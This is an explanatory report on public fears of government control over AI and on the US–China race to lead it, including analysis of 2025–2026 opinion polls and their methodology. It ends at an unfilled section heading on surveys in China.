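# Public fear of government control over AI and the race between states to lead it

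## The two fears, and what control and winning mean

A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the world's frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Governments buy these models, regulate them and increasingly treat them as a source of national power. Two fears dominate the politics of AI. Many people fear that a government, their own or a foreign one, will gain control of advanced AI and use it to dominate them. Many leaders fear that a rival country will develop it first, and conclude that their own country must win the race.

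Talk of an AI race echoes the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik 1 in 1957, people took it as proof that the United States was falling behind. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, describe the same reaction in January 2025, when the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a language model and Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". That July, President Trump declared that America was going to win the AI race. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) described the race as having "no clear prize or finish line". By September 2026, Trump had shortened the idea to "Whoever wins AI, wins", as Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

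### Three worries that often get mixed up

Some people worry that their own government will use AI to read every message and watch every camera, or use machines to replace police and soldiers who might have refused an order. It is hard to tell how common this fear is. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews survey research, mostly from the United States and Britain, and finds that the public supports regulation of AI but often has only low to middling trust in governments to do it well. This is a slightly different worry, because someone can doubt a government's competence without expecting it to use AI against them.

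Other people worry that a rival government will take the lead in AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples from American politics. Vice President Vance warned that if the United States paused for safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under the influence of the People's Republic of China. Schumer said that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Fear of China can be a case for less government as well as for more. Senator Ted Cruz used it to argue against European-style regulation, and lobbyists used it to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

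Another worry, held by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, is that racing makes everyone careless, whoever is ahead. Each country sees the other's investment as a sign of aggressive intent and invests more in response, which the other takes as fresh evidence that the threat is real. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps that each side means as defense leave both less safe. Companies cut testing, either because the pressure is real or because the race gives them an excuse, and commanders hand decisions to AI systems because humans are too slow.

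People can hold this last worry without thinking that any government is wicked. The obvious reply is that a state that slows down alone will lose if the other side keeps going. Arbel and Tokson answer that a lead is worth much less than racers assume, because rivals copy it quickly. Much of the disagreement between people who fear losing the race and people who fear the race itself is about how much a lead is worth.

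### Forms of government control

Government control of AI can mean anything from a contract clause to a state laboratory. The forms below run from weakest to strongest, based on how much of the technology the state holds.

The mildest form is control over terms of use. AI companies normally have policies that forbid certain uses of their models, but a government that buys a model can insist on different terms. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, ordered its officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Under such a clause, the department must still obey the law, but the company can no longer forbid lawful uses. The demand soon led to an open dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

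Access before release goes further, because the state can examine a model while hardly anyone else has it. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models have hacking abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory license. But the government also had other powers. That same month, as Garekar recounts, the White House banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It relied on export control law because no AI-specific safety law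 existed.

Under part ownership, the state holds shares in the company. In June 2026 Trump said that the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, on the political left, wanted to go further. A few weeks later, *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026) relayed an unconfirmed report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Nationalization, which transfers a company or a controlling share of it to the state, would be a much bigger step.

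The most extreme form of government control is a state-run project. The standard comparison is the Manhattan Project, the wartime program in which the US government built the atomic bomb. The closest American equivalent in AI is probably the Genesis Mission, a Trump initiative that is building a government platform for science and technology research, which the Department of War plans to use. It is still far from a state laboratory that builds frontier models in place of the companies.

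This ordering reflects how much the state holds, not how much a citizen should worry. A government with 5% of the shares and no board seat may have less say over surveillance than one with an "any lawful use" clause in its contract.

The January memo also links the two fears. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told commanders in it that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He told them to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably an AI system does what people intend. The order for "any lawful use" terms is in the same list of measures, which he introduced as essential "in this race". Defense One (2026), a news outlet that covers the military, counted "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the obstacles the strategy aims to remove. Hegseth had other reasons too, including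 a distaste for "utopian idealism", but the race was his reason for urgency. Company usage policies are one of the few private checks on what a government does with a model it has bought, and fear of a rival helped make the case for removing that check at home.

### Who builds the models, and why chips matter

In December 2026 the strongest models open to the public come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are some months behind. In an interview for *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), the economist Jason Furman counted the United States and China as the only two major players. He said Europe has "an OK one, but it's not in the running". CEPA, a think tank that studies European policy, rates Europe's models as mid-tier at best and notes that European computing still depends on the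 big American cloud companies.

Training a frontier model and running it for millions of users both take huge numbers of specialized chips. The leading designer of these chips is Nvidia, an American company. Chips matter so much politically because they are much harder to copy than ideas. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept quiet about the method, but DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors had learned where to put their effort simply by seeing o1 succeed. They contrast this with extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits on chips, where leads have lasted for decades because they rest on factories, enormous capital and unwritten know-how. The Modern War Institute, at the US military academy at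 West Point, concludes that when nobody can hoard ideas, military advantage goes to whoever has the computing power, the talent and the ability to adopt AI fast.

This is the logic of export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad. It's less clear how well they work. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes most Chinese models as built for Nvidia chips, which gives the controls some leverage. But Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, have begun to adapt new models to domestic chips, and the Asia Society expects cutting off American supplies to only speed this up. Arbel and Tokson add that o1 itself made having more chips less of an advantage, because it shifted part of the competition to algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate rather than follow.

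### What "winning" could mean

The simplest meaning of winning the race is having the best model at the moment. Furman doubts that this matters to most people. He compares the labs to carmakers whose cars go 300 miles an hour, then 400, then 500. Racing drivers will care, but everyone else will get by well at 100. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model "just may not work". This is a big exception because these uses worry governments most.

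A country could also win by having its AI used in the most offices, factories and foreign markets. JPMorganChase, the American bank, thinks the United States is betting on the most capable models and China on wide deployment, with cheap "good enough" models at home and exports to the developing world. But wide use may not lock users in. Furman points out that people joined Facebook because their friends were on it, whereas a ChatGPT user loses nothing when a friend prefers Claude and can switch fairly easily.

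Winning can also mean military advantage, which doesn't always go to whoever has the best model. CEPA gives the example of Ukraine, which has no leading AI company but has AI-enabled drones that can navigate and strike despite Russian jamming. This has raised the share of successful strikes from as low as 20% to as high as 80%. Hegseth also focuses on adoption in his memo, where he says he wants US forces to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release.

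Talk of a race gets its force from the idea that winning means gaining a lead in AI large enough to bring lasting power over rivals. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all others. How plausible this seems depends a lot on how one expects AI to develop. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* distinguishes people who expect sudden breakthroughs that give an overwhelming advantage to whoever gets there first from people who expect gradual progress in which adapting well counts for more. The analyst Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, is in the second camp. Wang says he is skeptical only of the decisive strategic advantage, not of AI, and would rather talk about winning "the AI future" by putting the technology to use across society.

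Arbel and Tokson argue that weapons technology has always spread, so a lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to conquer the rival, destroy its capacity for AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. Politicians who promise to win the race rarely say they mean any of these, and most presumably don't.

One country can be ahead on models while another is ahead on use. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* describes five separate races between the United States and China. Four are races to achieve something: to innovate, to bring AI into national security, to bring it into the economy, and to shape the world's AI industry. The fifth is a race to the bottom. A claim that somebody is winning, or a poll question about who is, means little unless it is clear which race is meant.

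### How to read the polls

Much of the evidence about both fears comes from opinion polls, which vary in quality. The best polls on AI use a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Many others use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys online. Pollsters can use quotas or weighting to match such a panel to the population on traits such as age and sex, but they can't fully correct for the sort of person who signs up. Dreksler and colleagues looked at 112 studies in a database covering 2014 to 2023 and found that only 18% used probability samples, while 39% used adjusted online samples and 43% used unadjusted ones. They also cite Pew Research Center findings that 4–7% of respondents from opt-in sources give bogus answers that lean positive, so if 5% of people in an opt-in poll support something strange, the true figure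 could be close to zero.

Even a perfect random sample can differ from the population by chance. The usual margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an even split among 1,000 people, that is about 3 percentage points either way. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, meaning that if pollsters drew the sample many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. The margin is wider for subgroups, at about 6 points for 250 Republicans within that sample. A change between two polls of 1,000 people has to exceed roughly 4 points before it is likely to be more than chance. The formula assumes random selection, so the margin reported for an opt-in poll is a rough guide at best.

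It also can't reveal whether a question or summary is misleading. In one British survey that Dreksler and colleagues discuss, 43% of people said AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits. A summary that gave only the last two figures would show twice as many pessimists as optimists but leave out the largest group. People also answer questions on subjects they know nothing about. In 2022 the polling company Ipsos asked about a politician it had invented, and 12% of respondents claimed to know a great deal or a fair amount about the politician. Yet 89% of the AI questions in the database offered no "don't know" option. This matters especially for trade-off questions, such as those about safety and a lead over China, because people who want both or have never thought about it still have to choose one.

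A poll's sponsor also matters. A company or campaign group that pays for a poll can choose the wording, publish the results that help it and withhold the rest. The strongest evidence that funding influences findings comes from medical research, where industry-funded studies more often reach conclusions that favor industry. Because that evidence comes from another field, it doesn't justify dismissing every sponsored poll on AI, but it is a good reason to read a poll's questions before its press release.

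## Polls on trusting governments with AI

Pollsters often ask Americans whether the government should do more to regulate AI, but seldom whether it might turn AI against its own citizens. Most questions about such misuse date from two weeks in late February and early March 2026, when the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Two advocacy groups and a think tank paid for them. Questions about AI and censorship are even rarer.

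### Fear of misuse

In the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), run for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation on March 6–8, the polling company Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults how much they trusted the federal government to use AI surveillance tools "without abusing them or violating Americans' rights". 26% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust, while 61% had not too much or none. Asked whether the government should be allowed to use AI to "continuously track and analyze" citizens' communications and movements, 24% said yes and 62% said no.

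Those gaps are far too wide to be chance, but the sponsor wants limits on government surveillance, and some of the poll's questions reflect that. One question began by telling people that some experts warn of "unprecedented government surveillance", and 76% then said they were concerned about it. Rocco (2026) announced the results for the group in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*. But when Morning Consult asked about limits on the government's use of AI surveillance, 57% supported them and 26% opposed them. The three-quarters figures were for concern about surveillance and for wanting human judgment in decisions to kill.

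A poll from the week before allows a rough comparison between fear of one's own government and fear of a foreign one. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports a survey of 1,976 adults on February 25 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. It found that 53% were very concerned about AI "being used for mass surveillance of American citizens by the government". The same share were very concerned about other nations using AI for military purposes against the United States, though I wouldn't put much weight on the tie. Democrats were slightly more worried about their own government and Republicans about foreign ones.

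All six uses of AI on the list scored between 53% and 56%, probably because many people were expressing general unease about AI rather than ranking threats.

The same poll suggests that people object mostly to surveillance without a warrant. About 70% agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without one violates the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. But 46% said the government should be able to use AI surveillance on specific targets if it has a warrant, and Republicans (51%) were slightly more likely to say so than Democrats (45%).

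Data for Progress (2026) surveyed 1,251 likely voters on March 6–8 for the advocacy group Demand Progress. It asked whether they agreed that the government should be able to compel AI companies to give it "unrestricted access" to their technology for analyzing citizens' personal data. 66% disagreed and 29% agreed. Even Republicans disagreed, by 52% to 40%, although 55% of them agreed when the access was for military operations and the question mentioned China and Russia.

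The best evidence on fear of political misuse comes from a question that doesn't mention AI. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) surveyed 1,003 adult citizens on June 15–18. Of these, 40% were very concerned that the government could use surveillance powers "to target political opponents or suppress dissent", and another 32% were somewhat concerned. A quarter said they had held back a post or message because they worried the government might be monitoring it, which is about as close as the polls get to censorship. On AI itself, 81% wanted the government to be open about when and how it uses AI in its decisions.

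The questions about AI surveillance are too recent to show whether the fear is growing.

### Demand for regulation

Polls about regulation are more common and often use better samples. The Associated Press-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel on September 24–28, 2026. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. People can hold this view without wanting the government to control AI. Only 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% said neither could be trusted.

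That last option matters a lot. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. On its own, this result would suggest that nearly every voter trusted one party or the other.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of the 1,330 adults surveyed between February 17 and March 20 said too little and 8% said too much. In the follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% of the 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July said too little. The rise could easily be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7.

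Annenberg's figures for independents show how fragile results from small subgroups are. In the first release, 72% of the 115 independents said "too little". When the center later counted people who hadn't named a party as independents too, the figure for the same survey fell to 61%.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, has the largest majorities. In it, 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing harm on their own. 52% worried more about humans, and 33% worried more about AI agents. Some of the 52% may have had governments in mind, but Quinnipiac didn't specify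 which humans it meant.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* uses a larger but opt-in sample of 5,154 adults, surveyed between July 5 and August 1, 2026. Of these, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

Yet most Americans doubt that the government will regulate AI well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively. In May, CBS News (2026) found that two-thirds of 2,064 adults doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately.

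The parties differ much more on some of these questions than on others:

| View (2026) | Poll | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs strict regulation | Rutgers | 59% | 62% | 57% |
| Very concerned about AI mass surveillance by the government | Morning Consult | 53% | 59% | 48% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | Pew Research Center | 67% | 74% | 61% |
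| Government has done too little to regulate AI (June–July) | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Very concerned that surveillance could target opponents or dissent | YouGov | 40% | 56% | 23% |

The gap is only 5 points on strict regulation but 33 points on political misuse, where it matters most who is doing the watching.

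### Views outside the United States

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, people chose between pairs of imaginary proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms held authority, and whether regulation was national or international. Comparing how often people picked proposals with each feature shows how much that feature mattered to them.

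Safety mattered most to people, who favored it over innovation by 12 percentage points. They also preferred government authority to self-regulation by firms, and international regulation to national, but only by about 3 points each. A 3-point gap means that people picked the government version roughly 51 or 52 times in 100, which is only weak support for state power.

Preferences also varied by country. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government authority, Brazilians leaned slightly toward self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Respondents preferred international regulation to national regulation in every country except the two leading AI powers. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Answers from China call for some caution because people there may be reluctant to say in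 a survey that they want less government authority.

Respondents preferred governments to technology firms as the authority over AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace. They could choose only between governments and firms, so anyone who would rather have had a court or an independent regulator couldn't say so. The preference for government therefore doesn't necessarily show trust in the police and the army.

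Military AI is the other area with good international evidence. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) used a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain and five European Union countries. Respondents judged six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they involved lethal force and how automated they were. Support was higher for non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, but respondents did not oppose all military uses of AI.

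The best predictor of support was whether someone thought AI was beneficial in general. The next best was how hawkish they were, meaning how ready they were to see military force as legitimate. The survey is therefore weaker evidence about trust in governments than its subject suggests, because many people seem to have answered based on their opinion of AI rather than of their army.

People who saw AI as risky were also more supportive of military AI, although the researchers had expected them to oppose it. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people may see military AI as a strategic necessity. If so, fear of AI can increase support for giving it to one's own armed forces, much as fear of a rival does. But this is only a correlation, and their reasons are unknown.

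### Why people want a regulator they distrust

In polls from February and March 2026, 65% of Americans told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 67% told Pew that they had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively. If both figures are right, at least 32% of Americans held both views, since the two shares add up to 132%.

These views partly fit together, because someone who thinks the government has done too little has good reason to doubt that it will act well. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to hold each view, which fits this explanation. But it doesn't fully explain why people would want more action from a government they distrust.

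People might distrust AI companies more than governments. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% of 1,002 registered voters in June 2026 saw Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future, against 47% for big government. The margin of error on a lead is about twice the margin on a single share, or about 6 points here, so voters may be evenly split despite the headline. The change since 2019, when big government was ahead by 58% to 35%, is much too large to be chance. Trump was president in both years, so a change of president can't explain it either.

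But when pollsters ask about companies and the government in the same way, respondents usually trust the government less. Pew found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it. Members of both parties had less confidence in the government than in companies. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 adult citizens in February and March, 47% trusted technology companies to use technology responsibly and 37% trusted the US government to do so.

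So greater distrust of companies can't be the main explanation. Lundgren and Tallberg's results also count against it. In their seven countries, neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government was significantly linked to support for regulation, but seeing AI as a high risk was. People seem to want regulation because AI worries them, whatever they think of the regulator. They may also want companies and the government to keep each other in check. Two-thirds of respondents in Morning Consult's February poll said companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government disagrees.

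People trust some government institutions much more than others. In the same YouGov survey, 58% trusted the military to use technology responsibly and 54% trusted law enforcement agencies, but only 42% trusted intelligence agencies and 22% trusted politicians. Because people trust the military and police most, distrust of "the government" is hard to explain as fear of soldiers and police with AI. The low score for intelligence agencies fits better with a fear of surveillance.

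People who call for regulation may therefore be picturing someone other than politicians in charge. When Morning Consult asked in February whom people trusted on AI decisions, only 22% chose the most popular answer, an independent scientific or ethics review board. The military and AI companies got 14% each, and 25% weren't sure. The 86% support in Quinnipiac's poll was also for independent safety standards. But 52% of Annenberg's respondents wanted the federal government to take the lead, and only 15% preferred the states. A better poll would ask each respondent who should write the rules, who should enforce them, and how much they trust each.

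Wanting the government to regulate AI is also different from wanting it to use AI. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Yet more voters disapproved than approved of every government use of AI in the poll, including law enforcement and immigration. The poll described these uses as multibillion-dollar contracts for big technology companies, so some people may have been objecting to the companies or the cost.

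Party loyalty explains most of the recent change in trust. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under Trump, the figure had fallen to 61% for Republicans and risen to 74% for Democrats. The switch seems to have come quickly. In a separate Pew survey from March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI (cited in The Next Web, 2026).

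This doesn't show up in national averages because the parties move in opposite directions. In Fox News polls, confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI barely changed, from 39% in 2023 to 36% in January 2026 (Draeger, 2026, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*). Rutgers found a similar reversal in confidence that AI itself will act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The presidency changed parties in that time, so people's feelings about the president probably affect their answers about the technology too.

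A president's name might also make government power more acceptable to his supporters. In the May edition of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77% of 750 Republican voters supported federal testing of advanced AI systems before release when the question described this as a plan Trump was considering. Nobody asked a comparable group without mentioning Trump, so the effect of his name is unknown.

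Which party holds the White House explains changes in distrust much better than it explains the overall level. Even with their own party in office, 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, and 61% told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that the government could use surveillance against political opponents or dissent. Republican distrust was even higher under the last Democratic president, and a future one could inherit any powers over AI that Trump's administration gains.

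## Polls on who leads in AI and whether leading matters

President Trump often says that the United States is ahead of China in AI. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) quotes him as saying in June 2026, "We are leading China by a lot." It is hard to tell whether Americans believe him, because two polls published within six weeks of each other that summer put the share who said their country was ahead at 12% and 51%.

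### Who people think is ahead

The lower figure is from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults on June 22–28. It found that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. Even among Republicans, only 17% said the United States was ahead, while 30% said China was. On the day Pew published these results, Trump again told an audience in Washington, "We're leading China", according to Seth and Quaggin's *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*.

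The higher figure is from Public First, a London consultancy that polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. People in the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam put the United States ahead, and people in the other 11 countries put China ahead. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* says that a "clear majority" chose China in each of the 11. But Wilkins's *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* gives figures for four of them, and China's share is below half in all four. The last column of the table shows the share of people who named neither country as the leader.

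| Country | Pollster | US ahead | China ahead | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Pew Research Center | 12% | 36% | 51% |
| United States | Public First | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Mexico | Public First | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| Britain | Public First | 26% | 44% | 30% |
| Canada | Public First | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| France | Public First | 27% | 40% | 33% |

### Why the two American figures differ

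The answer options explain some of the gap. Pew Research Center's questionnaire, *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), let people say that the two countries were "about equally advanced". Public First probably didn't offer that option, because its American results of 51% for the United States, 24% for China and 25% "don't know" add up to 100%.

Without an "about equal" option, people who think the race is level have to pick a country or say they don't know. That could raise either country's share but shouldn't lower it, so the missing option probably doesn't explain why China's share was 12 points lower in Public First's poll than in Pew's. Even if everyone who told Pew "about equal" had chosen the United States, China would still have led by 36% to 30%.

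The samples also differ. Pew recruits its panel by mailing letters to randomly chosen addresses, and Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points. The panel's cumulative response rate, which accounts for everyone who declined or dropped out since the first letter, is 3%, so even this sample could differ from the public in ways that weighting doesn't correct. If Public First used an opt-in online panel, as commercial pollsters usually do, its respondents probably use AI more than most people.

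But Pew's results suggest that this wouldn't matter much. Among both people who use AI chatbots and people who don't, 36% said China was ahead, while 16% of users and 9% of non-users said the United States was. Men, women, Republicans and Democrats were also each more likely to name China than the United States, so oversampling any of these groups couldn't produce Public First's result.

That leaves the wording of the questions as the most likely cause. Pew asked which country was "more advanced" in developing AI, while The Next Web describes Public First's question as being about "capability and innovation". Pew's wording may make people think of Chinese technology in general, such as electric cars and factory robots, and Public First's may make them think of the American companies behind the chatbots they know.

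Some evidence supports the first half of this guess. *What Americans Think About American Power Today* (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,500 adults from late 2025. Asked in which areas China had the advantage over the United States, 63% of respondents chose technology, as did 52% of Republicans. A survey could test the guess by putting each wording to a random half of the same sample.

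Many people probably don't have a firm view, so a question's wording can affect their answers without changing their minds. A third of Pew's respondents weren't sure who was ahead, and some of the others may have been guessing. Quoting either American figure without the other would be a mistake.

### Capability, trust and liking

In other countries, answers about AI may partly reflect how people feel about the United States. Council on Foreign Relations' *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability* cites 2025 Gallup polls from more than 130 countries, in which median approval was 36% for China and 31% for the United States. In Public First's poll, only 23% of Germans said the United States was ahead in AI.

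Many people seem to think that China makes the most capable AI and still don't trust it, which suggests they aren't just naming the country they like when asked who leads. Public First subtracted the share of people who distrusted each country's models from the share who trusted them. The United States scored +16, second to Japan's +22, while China came tenth with −8, according to Chen (2026), in *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*.

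Dislike of China could matter in the countries that put the United States first. Japan, India and Vietnam all have territorial disputes with China.

People's choice of products doesn't closely follow their opinions either. Most of those who said they distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, according to The Next Web.

People may worry more about AI itself than about the race between states to lead it. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third of Public First's respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of geopolitical rivalries.

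### How much Americans care about leading

Pew also asked how important it is for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) reports that 22% said extremely important, 21% very, 34% somewhat, 13% not too and 9% not at all. Pew's main result, 43%, combines the first two groups. That share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. The gap was wider by age, with 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30.

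RAND, a nonprofit research institution, seemed to find much stronger support. Its *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 members of its American Life Panel, who rated the importance of US leadership from 0 (unimportant) to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). Thirty-seven percent gave it a 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6. RAND asked whether the public agreed with the White House that AI is a contest the country must win, and called the answer "a resounding yes".

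Most of the difference comes from which answers each organization counted. RAND's 72% includes everyone above the midpoint of the scale, but Pew's 43% leaves out people who said "somewhat important". Including them raises Pew's figure to 77%, slightly more than RAND's. If RAND had counted only scores of 9 and 10, its figure would have been 44%, almost the same as Pew's 43%.

The polls still differ at the top of the scale, where 37% chose RAND's highest answer and 22% chose Pew's. RAND's wording probably raised its figure, because the label for a 10 mentioned the national interest and Pew's options didn't. RAND also asked about leadership in the "development and use" of AI, while Pew asked only about development. And RAND's survey came a few months after DeepSeek's success alarmed Washington. Because of these differences, the two polls can't show whether support for leading fell between 2025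 and 2026.

RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI, and 38% gave the maximum score. People who said they were more familiar with AI considered American leadership more important, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age, but they were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead. RAND concludes that many people want the United States to lead because they see opportunities in AI, while worry about China comes from broader views of the country. That is plausible, but the survey didn't ask people for their reasons.

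The polling company Verasight got a weaker result in a survey of 1,509 adults from July 30 to August 4, 2025. It published this as *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race*, but the majority, about 60%, includes 27% who were only "somewhat concerned". A third were very or extremely concerned, and 30% weren't concerned at all. The survey item, "Foreign nations winning the AI race", presupposes that there is a race, and respondents who doubted this couldn't say so, except perhaps by choosing "not at all concerned".

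Americans who want their country to lead don't necessarily want it to dominate. Smeltz and Dong, in *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, cite a 2023 survey in which 66% of Americans wanted their country to share world leadership and 22% wanted it to be the dominant leader. In the survey that Chivvis and colleagues report, 62% said their own lives wouldn't get worse if China overtook the United States in global power, and only 14% expected them to get much worse. Both questions were about power in general, and people could think a Chinese lead in AI would be bad for the country without expecting it to affect them personally. Still, most Americans don't seem to see the stakes as being as high as politicians suggest. None of these polls asked what people would give up to stay ahead.

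### Whether people in China see a race

Some scholars doubt that China is racing in the way American politicians describe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes one who argues that strong versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West and don't match how China talks about AI. This claim about public debate doesn't settle what ordinary Chinese people think. Public First didn't poll in China, so there are no comparable Chinese figures on who is ahead. The closest evidence comes from surveys on relations with the United States.

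For its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing surveyed 2,000 people online in July and September 2025. Only 8% chose technological competition as the most important factor in relations with the United States, while 52% chose economic and trade interests and 28% chose ideological differences. Respondents who chose trade may still believe there is a technology race.

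In the same survey, 79% agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise, and 44% saw a technological blockade of China as a high or very high threat, compared with 30% for uncontrolled general or superhuman AI. Many Chinese people may see the contest more as an American effort to hold their country back than as a race to be first. If so, they could support rapid development of Chinese AI without caring much about coming first.

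Even so, many people in China want their country to lead. Smeltz and Dong compare American surveys with one that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American think tank, and The Carter Center ran in China in 2025. In China, 76% called technology and innovation a very important source of their country's influence, compared with 62% in the United States. Among Chinese respondents, 41% wanted their country to have a dominant role in world leadership, nearly twice the American share in 2023.

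*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) is the only survey here that asked Chinese people directly about AI and the United States. It polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Of these, 61% thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, and 26% thought it would be safe either way. Of the risks in the survey, the students worried most about surveillance. They attend China's two leading universities, so their views are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

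### How far to trust surveys in China

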